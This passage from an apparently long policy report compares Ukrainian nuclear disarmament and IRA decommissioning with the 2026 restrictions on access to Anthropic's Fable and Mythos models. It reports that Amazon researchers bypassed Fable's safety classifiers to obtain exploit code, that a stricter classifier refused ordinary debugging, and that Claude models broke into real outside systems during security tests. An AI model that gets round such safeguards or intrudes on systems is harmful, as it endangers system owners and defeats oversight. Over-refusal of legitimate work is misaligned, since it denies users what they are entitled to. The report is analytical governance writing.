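Belarus had 81 strategic missiles with one warhead each. It joined the NPT in July 1993, according to a chronology from the Federation of American Scientists (1995). Kazakhstan had more to bargain with. It had 104 of the largest Soviet missiles and, by the count in the Arms Control Association's *The Lisbon Protocol At a Glance*, 1,410 strategic warheads. Its president followed Ukraine's position in early 1992, but by May he again preferred non-nuclear status, and Kazakhstan joined the NPT in February 1994. The Trilateral Statement promised both countries compensation for their uranium, and both received similar assurances in Budapest.

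The size of the arsenal therefore does not explain why Ukraine held out longer. Ukraine was also arguing with Russia over Crimea, the Black Sea Fleet and gas debts, and many of its politicians doubted that Russia accepted its independence. Budjeryn (2022) attributes the outcome in all three countries to their emerging ideas of national security, their domestic politics and American leadership, and thinks other writers have underrated the NPT's influence.

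Belarus has nuclear weapons on its soil again. Belarus and Russia both say that Russia has kept tactical warheads there since 2023, and Ukrainian Prism's *Putin and Lukashenko's Nuclear Blackmail* notes that Moscow formally retains operational control.

### The Nunn-Lugar programme

The American money came from a programme that Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar started in 1991, with an initial $400 million to help reduce the former Soviet arsenal. In Ukraine, the programme paid for dismantling missiles and bombers, moving warheads to Russia and protecting civilian nuclear material. It also built housing for missile officers who had lost their jobs (Budjeryn and Bunn, *Budapest Memorandum at 25*, 2020).

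The United States at first withheld this aid until Ukraine's parliament had ratified the Lisbon Protocol and approved joining the NPT. In June 1993 it offered to start paying as soon as Ukraine began taking warheads off its missiles. Ukraine could then receive aid for removing warheads without committing to complete nuclear disarmament.

Another danger was that a foreign government might hire unemployed weapons scientists. From 1994 a centre in Moscow, funded mainly by the United States, the European Union and Japan, paid such scientists to do civilian research, and a similar centre soon opened in Kyiv. Russia Matters, a Harvard website, describes this work as part of more than 20 years of American and Russian cooperation that also improved security at nearly 150 nuclear sites and turned 500 tons of Russian weapons uranium into reactor fuel.

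### The breaches of 2014 and 2022

In early 2014 Russian troops seized Crimea, and Russian forces instigated fighting in eastern Ukraine. Russia justified the seizure by calling the overthrow of Ukraine's president a CIA-backed coup and by citing its own security, but the memorandum makes no exception for a change of government. In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine on a much larger scale. Both attacks plainly broke the promises to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it.

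The memorandum's procedures did not reverse the first breach. The other signatories met in Paris on 5 March 2014, but Russia's foreign minister, who was in the city, did not attend. Ten days later Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea.

Some American officials argued that the United States had kept its word because it had not invaded Ukraine. At the conference that Budjeryn and Bunn summarise, Pifer rejected this argument because American negotiators had told Ukraine that the United States would care if Russia violated the memorandum. Western governments later sent weapons, but Budjeryn told Giacomo that they should have presented this help as fulfilling the memorandum. That would have shown other governments that a country that disarms can expect support.

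Ukraine's leaders now want firmer commitments. During peace talks in December 2025, Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha wrote that his country no longer trusted "empty pledges", according to Euromaidan Press' *We do not trust empty pledges anymore* (2025).

### Did Ukraine give up a deterrent?

Some people argue that Russia would never have dared to invade a nuclear-armed Ukraine. NTI's *Risky Business* reports both this view and the opposite one. Ukraine physically held the warheads and had a missile industry and many skilled engineers. Budjeryn and Bunn think it could have developed the missing parts of a weapons programme relatively quickly. Even in 1991, some American officials saw a Ukrainian nuclear force as useful protection against a resurgent Russia. The decision to disarm was also not entirely free. The National Interest's *Deceit, Dread, and Disbelief* recounts that Kravchuk complained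 in 1993 that Moscow and Washington were "twisting my arms painfully".

The other side replies that Ukraine could not launch the weapons and could not have maintained them for long. Budjeryn adds that the missiles were meant to fly 10,000 kilometres or more, so they could threaten few useful targets in Russia. The bombers' cruise missiles had a much shorter range, so that objection applies less to them. Ukraine would also have lost Western aid and loans if it had kept the weapons, while its economy was collapsing. Russia might have sabotaged the programme or attacked before Ukraine had working weapons, and Budjeryn and Bunn think it very possible that Ukraine would have lost its independence.

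Ukraine had no usable deterrent in 1992, but it might have had one by 2014 if it had got through the dangerous years in between. It gave up a long head start towards a deterrent, which was valuable enough that others compensated Ukraine for it. Nobody can say whether the compensation was fair without knowing how Russia would have reacted if Ukraine had kept the weapons. Pifer, who helped to negotiate the settlement and has reason to defend it, considers disarmament the right choice, and so does Budjeryn, who did not help to negotiate it. Both found that there was little fear in Kyiv at the time of a major Russian attack, and Pifer acknowledges that such a fear could have changed the outcome.

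### What would a state need before relying on another's AI?

A country that uses an AI model hosted abroad benefits from a capability that someone else controls. None of these writers on Ukraine discusses AI, so the lessons below are inferences from their evidence.

Ukraine did best with the fuel and the dismantlement money, which began to arrive long before the last warheads left. If either had stopped, Ukraine could have stopped shipping warheads. Nobody could provide security in stages like this, because Ukraine would need it indefinitely and had no warheads left to withhold after June 1996. A country that agreed to stop training frontier models could put its chips under outside monitoring a tenth at a time, in return for matching increases in access to the other side's models. But it would still need that access for years after the last of its chips came under monitoring.

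**Access that the host cannot cut at will.** Ukraine held the warheads, whereas the user of a hosted model has nothing if the host cuts access, as Anthropic did in June 2026. A host's promise to consult the user before cutting access would resemble Kravchuk's veto, which worked only if the general chose to call him. A stronger arrangement would put a copy of the model's weights in the user's data centre, on chips that could run the model without the host's permission. The user would also need engineers to maintain the system. The host would face a greater risk of theft and could no longer stop misuse, so it would probably agree only for models that were not especially dangerous. For more dangerous models, the user could at least keep a second supplier under a different government.

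**Enforceable remedies.** Ukraine's only remedies were to appeal to the Security Council, where Russia had a veto, or to call a meeting, which Russia could skip. An AI agreement could require the host to deposit money or reserve computing power in a third country, which would release it to the user if an arbitrator ruled that the host had broken the agreement by cutting off access. The arbitrator would have to rule within days if hospitals or armed forces depended on the model. The user could also keep the right to resume training its own models, though that would help little once it had sold its chips and its engineers had left. A determined host could still forfeit the deposit and cut off access, so the deposit would have to be worth more to the host than the cutoff.

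## How did Northern Ireland's armed groups come to disarm?

The weapons in Northern Ireland belonged to illegal armed movements, whereas in South Africa and Ukraine governments decided to give up weapons. The governments seeking disarmament in Northern Ireland did not know where most of the weapons were. These were familiar weapons, mainly rifles, machine guns and explosives, so we can learn little from the case about controlling a new technology. We can learn more about who moves first and how each side comes to believe that the other has moved.

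About 3,500 people died in the conflict, which began in the late 1960s. The Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA) fought to take Northern Ireland out of the United Kingdom and unite it with the Republic of Ireland. Loyalist groups, chiefly the Ulster Volunteer Force (UVF) and the Ulster Defence Association (UDA), fought to keep it in the United Kingdom. Sinn Féin was the IRA's political ally. Most unionists, who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, voted for the Ulster Unionist Party or the harder-line Democratic Unionist Party (DUP). The IRA was well armed, partly because Muammar Gaddafi had given it more than 130 tonnes of Libyan weapons in the 1980s.

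### Who should go first?

The IRA and the main loyalist groups declared ceasefires in 1994. Unionists and the British government wanted the IRA to hand over some weapons before Sinn Féin joined talks on a settlement. They feared that a party with a private army would threaten force whenever the talks went against it. In a January 1996 statement, the British government called the weapons the biggest single obstacle to confidence (*Mitchell Report, Statement to Parliament*, Department of Foreign Affairs, 1996, preserved in Irish archives).

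Republicans replied that nobody had asked the IRA to give up its weapons before the ceasefire, and that there would have been no ceasefire if anyone had. They suspected the demand was a tactic to delay negotiations. They also saw handing over weapons before a settlement as surrender, and the IRA did not think it had lost.

The British and Irish governments asked George Mitchell, a former American senator, to lead a panel on the problem. The panel, the International Body on Arms Decommissioning (1996), found reasonable fears on both sides but concluded that no group would give up any weapons before talks. It suggested that the groups disarm in stages while the talks went on. Parties would first have to accept six commitments, now called the Mitchell Principles:

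- to use only democratic and peaceful means
- to support the total disarmament of all armed groups
- to let an independent commission verify it
- to renounce force, or the threat of it, as a way to influence the talks
- to accept the outcome, and try to change it only peacefully
- to work to end the "punishment" killings and beatings that armed groups carried out

The IRA ended its ceasefire the next month with a bomb in London. It restored the ceasefire in July 1997, after a new British government stopped insisting that it hand over weapons first. Sinn Féin then accepted the Mitchell Principles and joined the talks. The IRA gave up no weapons during the talks, so in practice the settlement came before any disarmament, as republicans had wanted.

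### A target without a penalty

The Good Friday Agreement of 10 April 1998 created an elected assembly and a government in which unionists and Irish nationalists would share power. The parties promised to use "any influence they may have" to get all armed groups to disarm within two years of the referendums held that May. The armed groups did not sign, and Sinn Féin maintained that it could not speak for the IRA. The agreement set no penalty for missing the deadline.

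David Trimble, the Ulster Unionist leader, at first refused to share office until the IRA began to disarm. In late 1999 he agreed to share office first and see whether the IRA would then disarm. It did not, and after ten weeks the British government suspended the new institutions to keep him from resigning. The Northern Ireland Secretary, Peter Mandelson, told Parliament that this had been "a bruising experience for all concerned" (Hansard, 2000). Unionists had not got the progress they expected, and republicans resented a British minister shutting down local institutions.

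The IRA ended the stalemate with a smaller step in May 2000, when it issued a statement offering to let agreed outsiders inspect some of its arms dumps and return regularly to check that nobody had used the weapons. *Joint Statement by Tony Blair and Bertie Ahern* (2000) named the inspectors as Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, a former secretary general of the ANC. The British and Irish governments also moved the disarmament deadline to June 2001, as The Independent's *IRA says it will begin disarming 'within weeks'* reported.

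Ahtisaari and Ramaphosa inspected the dumps on terms set by both the governments and the IRA, according to their *Report on the First Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps* (2000). They probably saw three dumps. According to a BBC account reprinted by the Macau Daily Times, they went back twice in the following year and found the weapons still out of use. A senior DUP politician called the exercise a pretence. The IRA had chosen which dumps to show, so the inspections revealed nothing about the rest, but they let the IRA demonstrate some restraint before it was willing to destroy any weapons.

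| Date | Armed groups | Governments and parties |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 to 2000 | The main groups keep their ceasefires | The governments release more than 400 prisoners |
| December 1999 | The IRA names a representative to deal with the disarmament commission | Sinn Féin ministers take office |
| February 2000 | The IRA breaks off contact with the commission | Britain suspends the Northern Ireland government |
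| May and June 2000 | The IRA opens some dumps to inspectors | Britain restores the government |
| October 2001 | The IRA destroys its first weapons | Unionist ministers who had resigned return |
| October 2002 | The IRA breaks off contact again | Britain suspends the government over alleged IRA spying |
| October 2003 | The IRA destroys a third batch of weapons | Trimble withholds the response he had agreed to make |
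| September 2005 | The IRA destroys its remaining declared weapons | Britain is dismantling army watchtowers and bases |
| May 2007 | | The DUP and Sinn Féin take office together |
| June 2009 to February 2010 | The UVF, the UDA and smaller groups disarm | The legal amnesty runs out |

The suspensions may have put pressure on the IRA, since it offered the inspections three months after the first suspension. But both long suspensions also led the IRA to stop talking to the commission, and its offer was part of a package that included a later deadline.

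### Weapons "beyond use"

The two governments had set up the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning (IICD) in 1997. By 2005 its members were John de Chastelain, a retired Canadian general, Tauno Nieminen, a Finnish brigadier, and Andrew Sens, an American diplomat.

The UK Parliament's *Northern Ireland Arms Decommissioning Act 1997* protected people who brought weapons to the commission. Prosecutors could not charge them with possessing or moving the weapons as part of the scheme. They also could not use the weapons, or anything learned from them, as evidence against anyone for past crimes. The act banned tests to find out who had touched a weapon or where it had been. Ireland passed a similar law. Neither law pardoned murder, but police lost any evidence the guns might have provided, which was a real loss for the families of people killed with those guns.

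These rules eased a problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control between states, where inspectors learn things that the inspected state's rival can exploit. The security forces gave the commission their estimates of the IRA's arsenal, but the law barred courts from using most of what the commission learned.

The British act also defined "destruction" to include making a weapon permanently inaccessible or unusable. This allowed the IRA to put its arms "beyond use" without handing them to anyone. The commission never revealed the method. The IRA (2005) announced on 26 September 2005 that it had finished, in a two-sentence statement that did not mention surrender.

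According to the IICD's *Transcript of Press Conference given by the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (2005), de Chastelain told reporters that day that he and Nieminen had personally handled every weapon, including surface-to-air missiles and flame-throwers. They counted and weighed the weapons, but the law barred them from noting serial numbers. The Methodist minister Harold Good and the Catholic priest Alec Reid also watched, but the IRA allowed no photographs.

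The commission believed it had seen the IRA's whole arsenal. Its inventory was consistent with estimates by the British and Irish security forces, which agreed with each other, according to The Irish Times' *IICD report*. Much of the ammunition arrived loose and in many sizes, as if members had gathered it from scattered hiding places. The security forces had also heard that IRA members were searching the country for weapons. But De Chastelain acknowledged that the commission had "no way of knowing for certain". The estimates were broad ranges that had to allow for weapons lost, used or taken by breakaway groups, so they could also have been consistent with a modest hidden stock.

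Secrecy had already caused one agreement to fail. In October 2003, according to an IRA statement, each side had seen the other's planned announcements, and they had agreed on the order of events. The IRA would destroy some weapons, the commission would report on it, and Trimble would respond. The IRA did its part but would not let de Chastelain give details, so he could tell reporters only that he had seen "light", "medium" and "heavy" weapons. Trimble found this inadequate and did not make his statement. Another deal failed in December 2004 because the DUP's leader, Ian Paisley, demanded photographs, according to AgenSIR, an Italian news agency.

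De Chastelain had spent years asking the IRA to be more open, but he thought it would have destroyed no weapons without confidentiality. His experience suggests that the commission could only have achieved disarmament in secret, at least until the IRA's position changed. Because of the secrecy, many unionists did not believe him. Nieminen told the same reporters that people could rely on the word of the IRA, the commission or the two witnesses, but would have to trust someone at some point.

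The commission had planned to give its inventories to both governments once all the groups had finished, but it never did. In July 2011, Paterson's *Written Ministerial Statement Final Report of the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* quoted the commission's explanation that publishing the details could encourage attacks on groups that had taken risks for peace and discourage others from handing over weapons. The US State Department now holds the records. Neither government has therefore been able to compare the inventories with its own estimates.

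### What made disarmament acceptable

Prisoner releases gave the armed groups an early benefit. The Good Friday Agreement promised to free qualifying prisoners within two years, but only if their groups kept a complete ceasefire. The releases outraged many victims' families. They were almost complete by July 2000, more than a year before the IRA destroyed its first weapon. By then the governments had given up one of their best bargaining tools, though they could still send a released prisoner back to jail for returning to violence.

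Police reform weakened one of the IRA's reasons for keeping guns. Many republicans saw the IRA as the defender of Catholic districts, and in the late 1990s only about 8 percent of police officers were Catholic, compared with more than 40 percent of the population. A new police service replaced the old force in 2001 and for ten years recruited equal numbers of Catholics and non-Catholics. Sinn Féin did not accept the police until January 2007, after the IRA had disarmed. The DUP had made this a condition of sharing power, and the two parties formed a government four months later.

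Political office gave republicans another way to pursue a united Ireland. By 2003 Sinn Féin had become the largest nationalist party, and the IRA's weapons were an obstacle to the party's return to government. Outside pressure also grew after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which reduced American tolerance for the IRA, and again in the winter of 2004 to 2005, when police blamed IRA members for a huge bank robbery and a killing outside a Belfast bar. Because all these factors favoured disarmament, it is hard to say how much the political bargain contributed by itself.

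The loyalist groups had less to gain from disarming because their parties won few votes. Mitchell's panel had wanted disarmament to be mutual, but in September 2005 the UVF and the UDA were not discussing it with the commission. The UVF announced in June 2009 that it had disarmed, the UDA announced the same in January 2010, and several smaller groups followed the next month. The law probably influenced the timing, because it did not allow ministers to extend the amnesty beyond February 2010.

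### What remained

A January 2006 report by the commission, listed in Ulster University's CAIN archive, dealt with allegations that the IRA had kept some weapons. The commission stood by its earlier conclusion. Breakaway republican groups went on fighting, and de Chastelain said that some of the IRA's weapons had gone to them. He pointed out that anyone who wanted to make a bomb could still buy fertiliser and sugar. Disarmament could not remove the IRA's ability to fight, so it lasted mainly because the leadership no longer wanted to fight.

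The organisations also continued to exist after giving up their weapons. A government assessment in October 2015 found that all the main groups still existed, though their leaders were committed to peaceful means. 4ni's *Burrows Seeks New Security Review Of Provisional IRA And Paramilitary Groups* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the leader of the Ulster Unionists asked for a new assessment. That week the two governments received a report on how to get the groups to disband. It recommended setting up an independent body with a fixed end date and making no payments to the groups, according to The Irish Times' *Paramilitaries should receive no financial rewards for disbanding, report says* (2026).

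### What AI rivals could borrow

Writers on AI governance have drawn heavily on nuclear treaties but do not appear to have used Northern Ireland, so the two lessons below are inferences.

**Simultaneous steps.** If Washington demanded that China open its data centres before any talks on limits, Beijing would probably see this much as republicans saw the demand that the IRA give up weapons before talks. The two governments could instead declare their largest training runs on the same day and admit inspectors on the same later day. Each step should be small enough that either government could stop without serious harm if the other failed to follow. The collapse of 2003 suggests that they should also agree beforehand how much the inspectors will publish. Britain could risk releasing prisoners before the IRA disarmed because it would remain far stronger whatever the IRA did, but neither the United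 States nor China has that kind of margin in AI.

A commission acceptable to both Washington and Beijing could examine a developer's training records and report only whether it had kept to the limit. Engineers are working on technical ways to restrict what such inspectors learn, and the 1997 act suggests legal ones. The parties could forbid inspectors to record anything they did not need, and forbid governments to use their findings in sanctions or lawsuits. Finding members whom both governments trusted would be difficult. A mistake could also do far more harm than in Northern Ireland, where a few hidden rifles were unlikely to restart the war.

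Northern Ireland's method of verifying disarmament cannot be applied to model weights, because people cannot count and destroy software as they can guns. De Chastelain could hold each weapon and see that it would never fire again, but a developer cannot prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. An intelligence agency also could not give a commission a useful estimate of how many copies to expect.

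Checking declared stocks against outside estimates would work less well for chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that advanced AI chips, like nuclear material, can be counted. A commission could compare a country's declared chips with estimates based on factory output and sales, much as de Chastelain compared the IRA's weapons with the security forces' figures. But the chip estimates would also be wide ranges, as the estimate for smuggled chips already is, and a country could still train a powerful model with a stock small enough to hide within the range.

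## What happened when access to AI models was restricted in 2026?

In 2026 a company, and then the American government, restricted who could use particular AI models, whereas the earlier settlements dealt with weapons, materials and equipment. The government's restriction lasted only 18 days, but officials have since set up a long-term system for reviewing new models.

### From Glasswing to the shutdown

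In April Anthropic decided not to sell its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, because it was unusually good at hacking. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company instead gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers used them. DeCesare (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing & Claude Mythos*, describes the programme as an initiative across several industries. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much the model helped people find them.

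On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was meanwhile asking for stricter rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that political institutions react far too slowly to AI. He wanted mandatory tests for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

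Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that appear to be for help with an attack. Researchers at Amazon bypassed them and got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Their report reached the government.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied even to foreign nationals who were in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its customers would have struggled to check too. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that many businesses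 reach a model through internal tools and automated agents, any of which might pass on a foreign colleague's request.

### Is using a model an export?

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that foreign intelligence services might well want these models, but knows of no precedent for using that regulation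 against every foreigner.

Treating the use of a model as an export was also new. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote use, and this suggests that the bill's sponsors thought BIS lacked that power. The Biden administration's short-lived AI rule had covered the transfer of weights, not the use of a model.

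The government relied on the idea of a "deemed export" to cover foreigners already in the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in California, the law can treat this as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether answering a question releases the model, because the user never sees its weights, design or source code.

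The government could reply that access gradually transfers the technology through distillation (training a new model on another model's answers), which Anthropic has warned about. But BIS does not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable form as a deemed export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. According to the essay, there is no reason to treat distillation differently. The essay also considers law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that some individual answers might count as controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone build a controlled item. However, the order named the models, not any kind of answer.

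No court has settled the question. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American legal-software company, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company had been building Fable into its products and employed developers in Canada. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, it argued that no existing export classification covered models hosted in the cloud. Legion dropped the case once access returned. Its lawyer, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, warned that any company building on American AI still faced the same threat.

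### The argument over the bypass

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It described the bypass as narrow and the flaws it revealed as minor and already known. It argued that nobody could release a new model if every developer had to withdraw one over such a finding. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a law with a clear and transparent process.

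Anthropic later tested eight other models, including one of its own small, older models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight could write the same demonstration code as Fable. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also found general agreement that the abilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge. If so, the order denied foreign attackers nothing, at least for those flaws.

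Officials feared that hostile users would get past the safeguards and misuse the model, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The fear had some basis. Only the safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to sell openly, and the company had acknowledged that somebody would probably find a broad bypass eventually. An official could reasonably take a minor bypass as a warning. Dean Ball, a former Trump official who wrote the administration's AI plan, called the concerns "100 percent legitimate" but thought officials were probably overreacting (The Next Web, 2026).

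The order was poorly suited to this worry, though. It restricted foreigners, so if Anthropic had been able to keep the models on for Americans, an American criminal could still have used the same bypass. It also covered Mythos 5, although the report concerned Fable, so the defenders in Glasswing lost access to their best tool for two weeks.

### How access came back

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026), the list had more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. These institutions' foreign employees could use the model too. Fable stayed off the market until 1 July, the day after the government lifted all the controls.

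By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, a user who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Anthropic says the few replies that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and that it also looks for patterns of misuse. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often, including ordinary debugging, and security professionals had already complained that Fable refused too much of their work.

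The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers found them "extraordinarily strong". If that applies to the old safeguards too, it is unclear what problem the shutdown was needed to fix.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for official tests. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale that rates how serious a bypass is by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. By Anthropic's evidence, the June bypass would have scored low on added ability, since older models could do the same work.

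OpenAI avoided an order by complying in advance. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June but, at the government's request, gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, OpenAI said it did not want this to become how models are normally released. The administration approved a broad release on 8 July.

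### Review before release

The June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set out how future reviews would work. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers of these models may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can help officials choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

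Officials finished the detailed framework by early August but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing people briefed on the framework, that it covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, and that it does not clearly define either term. During a review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log everyone who uses it.

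The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, but critics with quite different politics think the government has introduced it anyway. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning advocacy group Center for American Progress, argues that a developer that has watched the government shut down a rival's product cannot freely refuse a request. A president could also use secret approvals to favour political allies. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank close to the technology industry, likewise describes the arrangement as involuntary preapproval. Lutnick's own announcement supported these critics, because he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

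The government has not stopped releases altogether, as some had feared. In June the technology-policy expert Saif Khan described its actions as almost a complete moratorium, but OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public within two weeks and introduced the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The standard such models now have to meet is still secret.

Secrecy also gives some companies an advantage. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. Companies that officials did not invite to the August meetings could not learn what it required, and Fortune (2026) found smaller laboratories unhappy about this. In September a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

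### Allies at the door

European governments were already asking for Mythos before the June order, but at first only a few countries, including Britain, could test it. By the NATO summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, Washington had cut off foreigners entirely and then reopened access in stages. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, reports that European allies were frustrated and were building their own defence AI. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that NATO had to adapt, because allies could have every capability their adversaries had if they moved first. Stanciuc expected the official agenda to barely mention the dispute.

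The August framework did not settle foreign governments' access to American models. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed as unknown to outsiders whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. An ally that builds its cyber defences on an American model therefore depends on decisions by both the developer and Washington that it does not control.

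Li (2026) writes in *AI's new gatekeepers* that China has also tightened its control over frontier models, and that governments in both countries want a say in when developers release models and who may use them. Although Beijing can stop the next release, it cannot recall the open-weight models that Chinese companies have already published.

### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require the leading developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block a risky training run. A developer with a much stronger new model would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan would give the government more power than it used in June, because officials could act before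 a model existed, but that power would come from a statute.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI and crypto czar, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). He had made the same charge in August (Fortune, 2026). In June, he had warned that restricting America's best models would hurt the country in its race with China. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that this divided Trump's supporters.

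The accusation of regulatory capture has some merit. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated approval process requires. As an invented example, if compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of its revenue on it, while a company with $100 million would spend 20 percent.

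But the waiting period would be hardest on the developer with the strongest model, which may well be Anthropic. A law limited to the largest developers would also exempt most startups until they approached the frontier. And the existing arrangement already favours the big laboratories, so rejecting Amodei's plan would not put smaller ones on equal terms. How much the law protected incumbents would depend mainly on where Congress set the threshold and who did the testing.

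### Measured against earlier settlements

| | June order | Review framework |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None; the letter was confidential until Bloomberg printed it on 16 June | Classified threshold, unpublished text |
| Benefits for those excluded | None | None promised to foreign governments or uninvited companies |
| Independent checking | CAISI, part of the department that issued the order | Officials from several agencies |
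| Appeal | One customer's lawsuit, with no ruling | The executive order creates no enforceable rights |
| Duration | 18 days | Since August, with no known end date |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is unequal, but countries without nuclear weapons could read its terms before signing, and those terms included a promise of help with civilian nuclear technology. A separate agency inspects these countries. Foreign users of Fable had none of this and had not agreed to anything. They regained access because Anthropic and the government reached an agreement, not because of anything they did.

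There is a case for keeping some of the criteria secret. When BIS published exact limits for AI chips, Nvidia designed chips that fell just inside them, and a developer could similarly train a model to do badly on a published hacking test. That justifies hiding the test questions, but not who decides, how long they may take or how a company can object.

Courts can check the government, but slowly. In a separate dispute, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. On 27 August a federal judge, Rita Lin, struck down the label as unconstitutional retaliation, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). That dispute lasted months, whereas the June shutdown ended in less than three weeks. An appeal against a similar order would have to be decided within days to be useful.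 The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, but with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a possible congressional override. It regards two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at this.

The order's short duration may mean that officials lifted it promptly once Anthropic fixed the problem, or that they had little reason to impose it. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, took the harsher view. In a post quoted by CyberScoop, he said the episode showed the dangers of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He noted that the same bureau was allowing sales of powerful AI chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds.

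### Control is not the same as safety

The episode is strong evidence that a government can cut off access to a hosted model. One letter to one company removed a product used by hundreds of millions of people worldwide within hours. Nuclear inspectors and chip regulators have never had a tool that works so quickly. But it works only where the developer keeps the weights and has to obey the government concerned, so Washington could not have done the same to Kimi K2.7.

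The evidence that the shutdown made anyone safer is much weaker. Neither the government nor Anthropic has identified an attack that it prevented. Anthropic did improve a classifier and promise more cooperation on testing, but it could have done both while the models remained available. The shutdown may have made the company act faster. It also took Mythos away from people who were repairing software, and nobody has measured how much harm that delay caused.

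Limits on customers also do not control what a model does when its developer runs it. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A licence requirement for foreign users would not have prevented any of these incidents.

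## What is the case for sharing AI widely, and what did earlier sharing do?

The shutdown of June 2026 strengthened the case for sharing AI widely, because customers around the world lost access to a tool after one letter from Washington. The risk of depending on a single supplier is only part of that case.

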